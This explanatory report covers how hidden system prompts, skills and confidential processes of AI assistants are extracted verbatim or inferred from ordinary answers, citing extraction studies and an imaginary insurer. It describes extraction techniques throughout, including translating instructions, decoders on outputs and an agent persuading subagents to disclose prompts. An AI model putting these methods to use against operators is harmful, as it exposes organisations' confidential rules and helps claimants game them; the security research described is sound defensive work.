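# Inferring an organisation's confidential processes from the behaviour of its AI assistant

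## What can an organisation's AI assistant give away?

Organisations of many kinds now offer AI assistants that answer customers' questions, settle small claims or check documents. Two assistants that run on the same language model (a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives) may still behave quite differently, because each organisation adds its own private instructions, documents, training data and written procedures. Customers never see this material, but they do see answers and decisions that depend on it. From enough of these, a patient person can often work out part of what the organisation meant to keep confidential.

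### How an assistant is put together

Most organisations start from a model that somebody else built. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams running AI agents, which are assistants that can use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Seventeen of the teams used a closed model, meaning that its maker sells access but doesn't release the model's files. Unless the organisation customises it, such a model would answer an insurance question from general knowledge of what household policies usually cover and what paperwork insurers tend to ask for.

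The organisation then writes a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that its software places before every conversation. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, compare it to the program logic of ordinary software, with the model as the engine that runs it. For example, an assistant instructed to refuse refunds after 30 days will turn down a late request that it might otherwise have answered with general remarks about refunds. Just over half of the agents in Pan and colleagues' wider survey had prompts under 500 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), but some prompts ran past 10,000. The long ones typically belonged to customer-facing agents, which need many guardrails, so the assistants that strangers can question are likely to have the most instructions.

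Many assistants can also consult a collection of private documents, called a retrieval corpus. When a question arrives, search software finds the passages that best match it and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets an answer include details that no general model could supply, such as the name of an internal form. The insurer Allianz has such an assistant, BRIAN, which uses internal guides to answer questions from its UK underwriters (the staff who decide which risks to accept). Customers cannot question BRIAN. But 69% of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey retrieve confidential data, and 40% mainly serve external customers, so some must do both.

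Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on the organisation's own data. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the effect persists with no document or instruction present. The model picks up the phrasing of the training examples, their usual outcomes and sometimes their content. Five of the 20 teams fine-tuned on worked examples and 14 used models as supplied. Teams told the interviewers that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and has to be repeated when the underlying model changes.

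Finally, an agent skill packages a procedure. In Agent Skills, an open format that Anthropic originally developed, a skill is a folder containing an instruction file and, optionally, scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent loads only the skill's name and description at the start, then reads the full instructions when a task matches. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) contrasts a retrieved passage, which might describe a process in a paragraph, with a skill, which gives ordered steps and prohibitions that the agent can follow directly. A skill therefore tends to show more in the assistant's actions and their order than in its wording.

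### An imaginary insurer

Imagine a home insurer whose assistant handles claims over chat. The assistant settles claims up to £2,400 by itself and refers anything larger to staff. The insurer doesn't tell customers about this limit. The assistant consults an internal claims manual. The insurer fine-tuned the underlying model on past customer chats and later added a skill for checking doubtful claims.

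| Part of the assistant | What the insurer put there | What it could betray |
|---|---|---|
| General model | A model that it rents | Which AI company supplies the insurer |
| System prompt | The £2,400 limit and the order to refer larger claims | The limit, and which claims get priority |
| Retrieval corpus | The claims manual | Approved repair firms, the rates they charge, planned changes to cover |
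| Fine-tuning | Past customer chats | Who the customers are, what they complain about, how readily staff gave way |
| Agent skill | The procedure for doubtful claims | Which signs trigger a fraud check |

Real insurers work in similar ways, though not always in secret. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that agents in Australia cut the processing time for food-spoilage claims under AUD 500 from around seven days to less than one, and that fully automated processing covered 49.7% of its German pet-insurance claims in 2025. Allianz can publish the AUD 500 figure because the Australian process ends with a human review, as its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes. The imaginary insurer pays small claims without human review, which makes the £2,400 figure worth knowing.

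Real assistants do contain facts like those in the table. Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, got more than four in five to disclose their system prompts, and classified the contents. Every leaked prompt contained the application's working rules. About 5% exposed workflow details, such as the names of tools and the inputs they take, and slightly fewer exposed material from private documents. Credentials appeared in 1.6%; the developer of a popular travel planner had written the access key for a mapping service into the prompt. A large insurer may well take more care with credentials than developers on these public app-building platforms, but it can hardly avoid writing its rules into the prompt.

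### The text, the function and the facts

People who probe an assistant want different things. Some want the hidden text, word for word. A competitor may instead want a working copy that settles claims the way the insurer's assistant does. A broker or a journalist may need only one fact, such as the limit, the names of the repair firms, or whether the insurer plans to drop flood cover.

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by target into copying a model's function, extracting its training data, and stealing or reconstructing prompts. It has no separate category for facts about the organisation, though these are arguably what the insurer would least like to reveal, and extracting one fact usually takes far less work than recovering a full text or making a good copy of the model. Some facts require specialised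 tests, such as membership inference, which checks whether a particular record or document is in a dataset, and property inference, which estimates something about a dataset as a whole, such as the share of customers over 70.

A working copy of a skill may not match its hidden text, for a reason that Tsai, Lu and colleagues (2026) set out as a short proof in *Daydreaming*. If two versions of a skill differ only in a note that the software never consults and that affects nothing it does, both produce the same spread of results on any task an outsider submits. The outsider cannot tell them apart by questioning, and if the two were equally likely at the outset, the best possible guess about which one the vendor uses is right half the time. The same is true of any difference in wording that leaves behaviour unchanged. Tsai and colleagues therefore judge a reconstruction mainly by how well it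 performs on new tasks, a measure of functional recovery, and treat resemblance to the original files as secondary.

### Asking for the text, or watching the behaviour

There are two broad ways to get at hidden material. Verbatim extraction means getting the assistant to output the hidden text. Behavioural inference means using the assistant's ordinary answers and decisions to work out what is hidden.

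Someone could learn a shop's refund policy by persuading a cashier to hand over the staff handbook, or by asking for refunds and seeing what happens. Suppose a customer gets her money back on items returned after 10 and 27 days, but is offered only a credit note after 33. When she has no receipt, the cashier refunds a £15 scarf on the spot but calls the manager about a £60 coat. Without seeing the handbook or anyone breaking a confidence, she can infer that cash refunds stop somewhere between day 27 and day 33, and that returns without a receipt seem to need a manager above some figure between £15 and £60. She cannot tell whether the limit is 28 days or 30, or whether the cashier was simply being kind about the scarf. More returns would settle the number of days, but she would have to try other cashiers to find out whether the first was being kind.

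The insurer's assistant can be studied in the same way. It pays a £2,300 claim within the hour and passes a £2,500 claim to a member of staff. An honest householder makes few claims and will see one or two such decisions, but a plumber who handles the paperwork for hundreds of customers will see many more without asking an improper question.

According to *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, people who use an application and observe the results "will almost certainly be able to determine many of the guardrails", even without the exact wording of the system prompt. One of OWASP's examples is a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a $5,000 daily transaction limit. OWASP offers no measurements, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since the limit is useful to the bank only if it affects decisions, and users can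 observe those decisions. OWASP's 2026 list has a category for "hidden context exposure". According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP advises developers to assume that outsiders could discover system prompts and policy information.

An obvious defence against verbatim extraction is to block requests for the text and answers that contain it. Behavioural inference is much harder to block because, as Tsai and colleagues point out, a service cannot refuse the ordinary tasks it exists to perform.

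### What the outsider gets to see

An outsider here is anyone who can use the assistant only as its customers do. Security studies call this person the attacker, whatever the motive. The outsider has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model or its files. Many services return only a final reply and perhaps a finished file. Others also display an execution trace, the record of which tools the agent called and what they returned, often so that customers can check the work. A trace might reveal that the assistant looked up a claimant's postcode before replying, which the reply alone would not.

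Tsai and colleagues describe a more revealing arrangement, in which the outsider knows the model and the surrounding software and can run the same task on an identical agent without the hidden skill. Any difference between the two runs must then come from the skill. Most outsiders can't make that comparison, so they risk mistaking a model's general behaviour for company policy. If the insurer's assistant asks for photographs of the damage, for example, the manual may require them, or the model may be doing what almost any model would do with a damage claim.

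A model's answers can reveal a secret without stating it. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, told it not to reveal the PIN, and asked it for lists of random integers. They threw out every list that contained the PIN or a near copy. They then put candidate PINs into the prompt one at a time, calculated how probable the remaining lists were with each, and guessed the candidate that made them most probable. With about 20 lists per PIN, they guessed 24 of 50 PINs exactly, whereas a random guess would be right one time in 10,000. The calculation needs the model's weights, which customers of an assistant built on a closed model do not have.

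Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tried to recover secret numbers from the text that eight commercial models produced, without access to the weights. All eight models refused to reveal the secret when asked directly. The researchers planted numbers of their own choosing in a model's instructions, collected its answers to harmless requests, and trained a small decoder to link answers to numbers. They then tested the decoder on answers from the same model with a new number in its instructions. Their best exact recovery rates for four-digit numbers were 82% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, they never beat chance at that length.

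Although £2,400 has four digits, the 82% figure does not estimate the insurer's own risk, because an outsider would have to know the number's length in advance and train a decoder for the right model. The system prompt would also have to name the limit as something to protect, since a general instruction to be discreet gives the decoder no signal to detect. Comparing claims of different sizes looks like a much easier way to find a settlement limit. The experiments matter more for secrets that never affect a decision, such as an account number, which the refund method could not reveal.

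### Why organisations mind, and who else is asking

The most obvious worry is that a competitor will copy the process. Tsai and colleagues describe vendors in law, medical coding and security operations that sell the results of specialised agents but keep the expertise to themselves. The vendors' terms of service forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service or use its outputs to build a competing one. The insurer's procedure for doubtful claims may reflect years of expensive mistakes, and a rival that reconstructs it can benefit from those lessons without making the same mistakes.

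The settlement limit raises a different problem because people can game it. A householder with £1,500 of water damage who knows that nobody looks at claims below £2,400 may be tempted to claim £2,350. The manual matters most in negotiation, because a repair firm that learns what the insurer pays other firms has little reason to quote less.

Many people draw the same inferences for good reasons. A customer whose claim has stalled may fairly wonder whether its size caused the delay. An auditor may need to know whether the assistant treats similar claimants alike, and the assistant's behaviour is better evidence of this than the manual, which records only what the insurer intended. Security testers look for leaks so that the owner can fix them. Yang and colleagues reported the leaks they confirmed to all six platforms, and two of the companies, Alibaba and Baidu, classed them as medium-severity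 vulnerabilities.

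## How often do assistants repeat their hidden instructions word for word?

In large tests of public applications, the success rate for extracting an assistant's hidden instructions word for word exceeds 80%, though the newest models from the leading companies seem to resist extraction much better. This rate is the baseline for judging behavioural inference, because getting an assistant to recite its instructions is the easiest way to learn them. If that nearly always works, an outsider has little reason to infer them by submitting claims of different sizes and comparing the outcomes.

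Assistants can recite their hidden instructions because the operator's system prompt and the customer's message reach the language model as one stream of tokens, with labels marking who wrote what. Developers train models to follow the operator when the two conflict, a ranking that researchers call the instruction hierarchy. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, stress that a model has to learn this ranking and can still get it wrong. Many successful requests for the system prompt resemble routine text work, such as asking the model to translate or reformat it.

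### 1,200 applications on six platforms

Yang and colleagues sampled 200 applications from each of six platforms where people build and publish assistants: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, and platforms run by ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They chose applications with different levels of popularity and kinds of use. They sent every application a set of extraction queries that security enthusiasts had already published, repeating each query ten times because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

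Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (89%) disclosed their system prompts. The rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms, though the paper does not show which platform had which rate. An application counted as leaking if any one query succeeded, so these figures apply to someone who tries a list of queries, and a single attempt would fail more often.

Studies limited to OpenAI's platform found similar rates. Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, tested 10,000 custom GPTs (assistants that users build on top of ChatGPT) and obtained the instructions of almost 99%. Undisguised requests were enough for 9,515 of them. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) reports success rates between 89% and 95%, depending on the category of GPT.

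Extracting hidden instructions used to take more skill. In *PLeak*, Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tried earlier researchers' hand-written queries on 50 Poe applications, and the better set recovered the exact prompt of only 20%. They then built imitation applications with known prompts, ran a computer search for strings of tokens that made the imitations repeat those prompts, and sent the same strings to Poe. Combining the replies to several strings raised the rate to 68%. Two years later, Yang and colleagues did better with queries that anyone can copy from the internet, partly because they also accepted output whose meaning stayed consistent, while Hui and colleagues counted only exact matches.

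It is hard to say how far these rates apply to a large insurer, because nobody has published a comparable measurement of assistants that large firms run themselves. Most of the applications probably come from individuals and small firms that type a prompt into a form and leave security to the platform. An insurer can put its own software around the model and check answers before customers see them, but it would probably rent the same models.

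### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues report that every leaked prompt contained working rules detailed enough for someone to rebuild the application. Far fewer applications leaked workflow details (5.1%, or about 54 applications), private documents or credentials. Another 2.9% revealed the developer's own details, in some cases a home address.

For the imaginary insurer, a leak of this kind would very likely reveal the £2,400 limit and the instruction to refer larger claims, because the assistant cannot apply rules that nobody has given it. It would not reveal the claims manual, apart from any passages pasted into the prompt. Extracting a system prompt word for word therefore exposes the part of a process that the organisation wrote out for the model. It leaves out whatever is in the retrieval corpus, in ordinary software or known only to the staff who handle referred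 claims.

The 5.1% figure for workflow details is a share of all leaking applications, and two of the six platforms mainly host simple assistants that consist of little more than a prompt. The share is presumably higher among applications that have a workflow, so the low overall figure is little reassurance to a business that automates a multi-step process.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure in their prompts, so such an instruction is not enough by itself. It may still help, because the 136 applications that didn't leak may have had such instructions more often, but nobody could read their prompts to check. Yang and colleagues also wrote to 368 developers whose contact details they could find. Many of those who answered were surprised that customers could obtain the prompt, and some then removed personal information or cancelled exposed keys.

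### How anyone knows that the text is real

Language models are good at writing plausible system prompts, so an outsider who receives a set of instructions may be looking at the insurer's prompt, a loose paraphrase of it, or something the model made up. Without the original, the outsider cannot check which it is by comparing the two.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, proposed asking for the hidden prompt in many different ways and checking whether the replies agree, because invented prompts should vary between replies, while copies of the real one should match. They tested this on 11 models whose prompts they had set themselves, using up to 105 queries per prompt, which cost under a dollar per prompt on GPT-4. A small model trained on 16,000 extractions used the agreement among replies to estimate how much of the true prompt each one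 contained. When its confidence was above 90%, the extraction was genuine more than nine times in ten on most models, and about eight times in ten on Alpaca-7B, a small early model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that extractions from commercial products generally can't be checked, because the companies keep the prompts private.

Yang and colleagues faced that problem 1,200 times. Where they could reach a developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise they counted a leak only if the same query produced consistent content in at least 7 of its 10 runs and two researchers, reading the logs separately, both judged it genuine. Since they wrote to only 368 developers, most of the 1,064 cases were probably judged by the second method. The procedure is sensible, but repeating one query is a weaker test than varying it, because a model can produce the same invented text ten times, especially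 if the wording of the request hints at what the answer should look like.

Wei and colleagues made three differently worded attempts on each of 500 applications, chosen at random from those that had revealed their text in response to plain requests. In about 80% of cases the three texts were nearly identical. They also took 50 prompts extracted from applications that had not revealed them at first, built a copy from each, and put the same questions to the copy and the original. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the copies' answers scored 0.81 against the originals' answers, nearly as high as the 0.83 between two answers from the same original. However, the test questions were the sample questions on each application's welcome page, and a copy that lacked a rule for some unusual case would easily pass them. The copies also had the originals' names and public descriptions, which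 would account for some of the resemblance.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the limits of consistency most clearly. In a small initial experiment, the researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its system prompt, and it supplied 6,973 tokens of instructions. Its subagents, the helpers to which it delegates parts of a job, at first refused to disclose theirs, but Claude Code persuaded them when the researchers told it to try. The team then built an agent to extract system prompts systematically. It had 20 attempts per model and 28 techniques, half of them single messages and half longer conversations. It favoured techniques that had worked before but still tried neglected ones.

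Zheng and colleagues report a 100% success rate in extracting hidden instructions from 41 commercially available models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They counted an extraction as successful if the texts from different attempts had an agreement score of at least 0.7. They graded only 2% of the extractions as verbatim. Another 29% gave detailed rules, and 68% offered little beyond the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those consistently gave a false answer however the agent asked.

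Some of these models may have had no hidden prompt to recover. The team used them through OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, and models used this way often have no operator instructions. They can still describe the principles they learned in training, and will do so in much the same terms each time.

Zheng and colleagues got better results where they could check against a true text. Their version of Grok 4.1 Fast's prompt scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning to the prompt that its maker, xAI, had published. Their version of one Claude Code subagent's instructions scored 0.94 against text that others had taken from the installed program. They also tested four models whose prompts they had set themselves, and agreement between attempts correlated closely with similarity to the true prompt. But agreement overstated accuracy. When agreement was between 0.70 and 0.75, just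 past the threshold for success, similarity to the true prompt was only 0.58 to 0.65.

An outsider questioning the insurer's assistant should therefore trust some parts of its answers more than others. Almost any claims assistant, asked for its instructions, might say that it must be courteous, avoid legal advice and pass complaints to staff, so finding those points in five extractions proves very little. Finding £2,400 or the name of an internal form in all five is much stronger evidence that those details come from its instructions, because general knowledge of insurance would not supply either.

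### Copying a skill

Once an agent has loaded a skill for a task, the skill's instructions are part of the same text as everything else the agent reads, and an outsider can ask for them too. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works when the true file is known. They installed ten popular published skills in OpenCode, a coding agent that can run on many models, and tried to obtain the instruction file of one that helps users find other skills.

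GPT-5.4 wrote ten basic requests, and the researchers' software turned each into twelve versions, with or without a cover story and with or without added structure such as worked examples. They sent these 120 queries to agents running on five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, up to three times each, and scored the best reply. They counted a reply as an exact success if it contained the whole file, ignoring capitals and spacing. Plain requests succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with 72% for versions that prompted the model to reason step by step.

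Exact matching undercounted disclosure. It recorded almost no successes with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because the output garbled some characters, although its overlap with the true file was about 99% under several kinds of request. A second AI model compared each reply with the file and estimated that plain requests disclosed 91% of the content on average across the five models. Wang and colleagues also extracted the skill through the ChatGPT and Claude websites, in single demonstrations.

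These numbers probably overstate the risk for a business that uses its agent for customer service. The target was a public skill, and in the main experiment the agent had no instructions to keep it confidential. A coding agent has little reason to withhold a file that its own user has installed. When Wang and colleagues added protective instructions, the agent stopped producing exact copies but still revealed much of the meaning.

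Leaking a skill also has larger consequences than leaking a system prompt. The insurer's prompt would reveal a limit, while its skill for doubtful claims would reveal the checks in order, including the signs that trigger them, which is what a dishonest claimant would want to know.

### A secret that no model could guess

Serpa and colleagues avoided the verification problem by giving each model a system prompt that contained a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. No model could guess such a code, so a reply containing it proves a leak. They tested all 363 text models that OpenRouter offered on 6 October 2026, excluding duplicates. An AI agent directed by a human researcher questioned the models.

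The agent extracted the code from 296 models, or 86% of those the team could question. Another 17 models were unusable for technical reasons. The agent's first approach, translating the instructions into French, was enough for 116 of the 296. Four models released after 6 October, including Mistral Large 4, also revealed their codes.

Fifty models did not reveal the code, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, while slightly older members of the same families, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.5, revealed it. The researcher and the agent then held another 2,700 or so conversations, mostly with the resistant models, and obtained one more code. Serpa and colleagues point out that a failed attempt does not prove that a model is safe, since an untested technique might succeed. Still, so many failures suggest a real improvement.

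Earlier results suggested that resistance varies even between versions of a model. In *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Das, Amini and Wu (2025) extracted 97% to 99% of a set of short prompts from GPT-4, depending on the technique, but only 29% to 41% of the same set from its successor, GPT-4.1. They extracted 63% to 80% of a set of longer prompts from GPT-4.1, so the improvement did not extend to every kind of prompt.

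The baseline for any one assistant therefore depends a good deal on its model, and many organisations use cheaper or older ones. A planted code is also an imperfect stand-in for a business rule, because the model was explicitly told to guard the code and never needed it for its work. The insurer's assistant, by contrast, has to use the £2,400 limit and talk to customers about the result. If it declined to recite its prompt but told a customer that larger claims go to a member of staff, a test that looks only for exact text would record no leak.

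## Can hidden instructions be reconstructed from ordinary answers?

Hidden instructions can be reconstructed from ordinary answers, though mostly in outline. Researchers have worked out an assistant's role, manner and range of tasks from its answers to polite questions, then written new instructions that make a model behave in much the same way. They have had much less success with exact figures, exceptions and conditions. The technique matters more as the newest models get better at refusing to recite their prompts, because they still have to follow the instructions they won't disclose.

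Some researchers train or direct a model to reconstruct the prompt from answers. Others investigate one feature of the prompt at a time and combine their findings into a copy. *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2024), an early attempt, used elements of both approaches. Its software predicted from an answer whether the prompt was a plain request, gave the model a role or contained worked examples, then wrote a likely prompt based on that prediction.

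### Training a model to work backwards

Anyone who can collect many prompts and the answers they produce can train a second model to reconstruct a prompt from its answers. Researchers call this language model inversion. Earlier methods needed the probabilities that the target model gave to each possible next token, which many commercial services don't reveal. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduced output2prompt, a method that needs only the text of the answers.

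"Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs" describes a small model trained to reconstruct system prompts from ordinary answers. To create the training data, GPT-3.5 wrote a system prompt of about 200 tokens for each of 26,000 custom GPTs, based on their names and descriptions. GPT-3.5 then ran under each prompt and answered four questions a curious customer might ask, such as what the assistant is useful for. Each question asked for 16 short items, which made 64 per prompt. Training on 25,000 of these sets took about four hours on one graphics processor, partly because the model encodes each answer separately instead of comparing words across answers.

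The team scored each reconstruction by its cosine similarity to the original prompt. Software turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. On 1,000 new prompts that GPT-3.5 had written in the same way, the reconstructions averaged 98.1 out of a maximum of 100.

Real prompts were harder to reconstruct. On 29 system prompts from the GPT Store, the average was 89.9, and a separate measure of shared wording fell from 36.8 on the synthetic prompts to 6.4. GPT-4o, a stronger model, judged that 99% of the synthetic reconstructions were likely to produce outputs similar to the original's, but only 19 of the 29 real ones. The synthetic test was easy because one model had written both the training and the test prompts from the same instructions. *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks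 on In-The-Wild Prompts* (2025) similarly objects that earlier work in the wider field had mainly used academic datasets.

The four questions all ask the assistant about itself, so the method falls between asking for the text of its instructions and watching its behaviour. It works because an assistant's description of what it does tends to paraphrase its instructions. It fails where instructions apply only under some condition. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe a prompt that makes a history tutor act as a technology forecaster when the user types a certain word. Someone who never types the word would recover only the history tutor instructions. The imaginary insurer's £2,400 limit is a similar condition, which an assistant describing its services would not necessarily mention.

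### Working from fewer answers

Training an inverse model takes many examples, and output2prompt used about 1.9 million answers. Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, did no training and instead had GPT-3.5 guess a prompt from only five answers to it.

Guesses at the hidden prompt were too specific when they were based on only one answer. Given a reply about ideas for start-up companies, GPT-3.5 included "customer service" and "cybersecurity" in its guess at the prompt, although these were just details of that reply. Comparing five replies made it easier to separate what the prompt required from what the answering model happened to add.

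Li and Klabjan then refined the guesses. GPT-3.5 wrote five candidate prompts, and the researchers ran each one and measured how many words its answer shared with the original five answers. GPT-3.5 described how the answers differed and revised the candidates, and the best ones went on to the next round. After five rounds and 230 queries, the highest-scoring candidate became the reconstruction. On 100 elaborate role-playing prompts, these reconstructions were 2.3% or 8.1% closer to the originals than output2prompt's, depending on the embedding model used to measure similarity.

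Prompts that restrict the form of the answer were the hardest to reconstruct. One told the model to act as an artist, drawing in keyboard characters whatever object the user named, and to write nothing else. All five answers were the same drawing of a cat, so the reconstructed prompt was a request to draw a cat rather than any object the user named. For the same reason, an assistant's instructions are harder to reconstruct when its answers are short and uniform.

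In *PTP* (short for previous-token prediction), Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) reconstruct a prompt from a single answer, using a model that predicts the previous token instead of the next one. They started the target model from each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in its vocabulary, let it continue for up to 256 tokens, reversed the results and trained a new model on them from scratch. They then trained it a little further on 400 real prompts and the target's answers to them. Given an answer in reverse order, the trained model continues by writing the prompt, last word first.

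For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, this method had an exact-match score of 64.8% on 100 test prompts, against 25.4% for the best version of output2prompt. The paper defines an exact match as a prompt identical to the original, but the unrounded score, 64.77%, cannot be a simple share of 100 prompts, so it is presumably an average over tokens or repeated runs. Output2prompt scored slightly higher on similarity of meaning, at 89.4 against 86.1. When the answers came from Llama 2, a model from a different family, the exact-match score fell to 17%.

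This is the most precise method so far, but it has not been much of a threat to hidden instructions. The prompts were users' questions of around 25 to 30 tokens, with no system prompt to recover. Someone questioning the insurer's assistant already knows the question they typed and wants the standing instructions. Each training pass also takes about 38 million tokens of the target model's free-running text. An outsider would have to get this from the underlying model, since a claims assistant would not produce it. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) aims to recover system prompts from several answers, but assumes the attacker has the model's weights.

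### Building a copy one element at a time

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Prompt Elements*, set out to copy what a system prompt does without recovering its text. They call this prompt cloning. They start from the premise that differently worded instructions can have the same effect, which Tsai and colleagues proved for skills. In one example, two differently worded prompts for an assistant that polishes prose produced very similar edits, while the same model with no prompt offered a choice of casual and poetic alternatives.

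They began with 250 published system prompts and kept the 170 that met their standards of quality. A language model split each prompt into parts, and software grouped parts with similar meanings. Counting the groups showed which parts turned up most often, and these became a standard list of elements. For an assistant that helps people bake cookies, the elements were:

- its role (a cookie company's helper)
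- its tone (warm, energetic and humorous)
- its goal (helping with recipes and baking)
- its steps (asking for clarification when it needs it)
- its constraints (using simple language and steering the conversation back to baking)

The researchers then wrote harmless questions aimed at each element and used a language model to generate more. To learn about tone, for example, a user might remark on how pleasant the conversation is and ask how the assistant manages it. The baking assistant's prompt told it to curtly refuse anyone who probed its instructions, but the compliment did not look like probing, and the assistant replied with a list that included positive energy, humour and encouragement.

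Next they split all the answers into sentences, grouped those that meant roughly the same thing and kept the longest from each group, assuming that longer sentences carry more information. The choice of sentence hardly matters, since the shortest ones did very slightly better in the paper's own comparison (0.651 against 0.645). Together, the longest sentences formed the first version of the clone. Finally, a language model compared the clone's answers with the original's and suggested changes, and the researchers kept only those that raised the similarity.

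Because the clone consists of the assistant's own sentences, it probably mixes the operator's instructions with habits of the underlying model. This may explain why, when the researchers ran both prompts on Qwen-Plus, the clone's answers were, surprisingly, slightly closer to those of the original GPT-4o application than the original prompt's answers were (0.637 against 0.622). A clone that describes GPT-4o's habits would help another model imitate them. That is more useful to a competitor who wants a working copy than to a journalist who wants to know what the company told its assistant to do.

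### Which questions reveal most

Qian and colleagues sorted questions by how much freedom they give the assistant in answering. Closed questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", have one right answer. Open questions, such as a request for a poem, have no expected answer. Semi-open questions, such as "Why is the sky blue?", set a definite task but let the assistant choose how to answer.

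Closed questions reveal little because a model gives much the same answer whatever its instructions. On one closed question, GPT-4o with no system prompt scored 0.89 for similarity to the original application, and the clone scored 0.88. Answers to open questions can vary widely even without a change of prompt, and two poems from the same assistant may have little in common. In one case the original application's answers matched each other at only 0.73, while answers from the model with no prompt matched them at 0.97, so an outsider could not tell the effect of the prompt from chance. On three semi-open questions, however, the median score was about 0.77 without a prompt and between 0.83 and 0.85 with the clone.

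A customer of the insurer might therefore learn more by asking what to do about a collapsed kitchen ceiling than by asking when the policy expires or for a story about a flood. The assistant would have to choose a tone and an order for its advice, perhaps safety first, then photographs, then the claim form.

The three categories are less useful for making decisions. "Will you pay a £2,300 claim immediately?" is a closed question because it has a one-word answer, but that answer depends directly on a hidden rule. Closed questions reveal little in these experiments because no system prompt would change the answers to the ones chosen.

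### What "85% similar" means

The abstract of the cloning study reports up to 85% semantic similarity. This figure measures how alike the applications' answers were, not how much of the prompt was recovered. For each of 282 semi-open questions, the researchers collected three answers from the original application and three from each alternative, and scored the similarity of the answers in pairs. They took the median and the highest score for each question, then averaged the medians and the highest scores separately over all the questions.

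| Instructions given to GPT-4o | Average of the median scores | Average of the highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.683 | 0.756 |
| First clone | 0.743 | 0.818 |
| Clone after revision | 0.762 | 0.849 |

The 85% is the bottom right-hand figure, so it describes the best-matching pair of answers to each question. The median, 0.762, is a better guide to what a user of the clone would typically see.

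The baseline for both figures is the top row, where GPT-4o with no instructions already had a median score of 0.683, because any two sensible answers to the same question have a lot in common. The revised clone scored about 0.08 higher. The paper reports this as a relative gain of about 8%, but 0.08 is about 12% of 0.683. The gain is still modest, at about a quarter of the gap between the unprompted model and a perfect score of 1.

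That last comparison sets a slightly unfair standard, because a perfect score is out of reach. The study sets the original's similarity to itself at 1 by definition, but a model rarely gives the same answer twice. When Wei and colleagues compared copied GPTs with their originals, two answers from the same original scored only 0.83 on their scale. If the ceiling here is close to that, the clone is more similar to the original than its score suggests.

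Other choices in the study also make the clone look better. The researchers picked the 282 questions because the system prompt changed the answers to them, so the average customer's question would probably show a smaller difference between the clone and an unprompted model. They do not describe a separate set of questions for the revision stage, so some of the last improvement may come from fitting the clone to the test. No human judged the answers. The results are good evidence that traces of a system prompt can be recovered from ordinary answers, but weak evidence that a clone could replace the original.

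### Copying applications that people use

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PRSA*, tested a related method on commercial prompts, some of which they bought from a marketplace. Sellers there typically show one example input and its output, and the researchers tried to infer the prompt from that example.

One group of researchers expected guesses about prompts of the same kind to go wrong in the same ways. For each of 18 categories, such as emails or travel, they took about 50 public prompts, had a language model guess each one from an example of its use, and compared the guess's output with the real output. In emails, the guesses tended to miss the topic, style and logical structure, so the researchers had the model focus on those features when it guessed the target prompt. In a second stage, software removed words that came from the example rather than the prompt, so that a prompt for advertising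 any product would not become one for advertising mobile phones.

A copy counted as a success only if its outputs were close enough to the original's in meaning, grammar and structure. Yang, Li and colleagues scaled these scores by how closely the original's own repeated outputs matched, since even a perfect copy would not reproduce them exactly. They succeeded with 46.1% of marketplace prompts written for GPT-4 and 31.7% of those for GPT-3.5. They also succeeded with 52% of 100 popular GPT Store applications, all described as having instructions against leaking. On the same applications, Output2prompt succeeded with 39% and PLeak, Hui and colleagues' search for strings that reveal prompts, with 31%.

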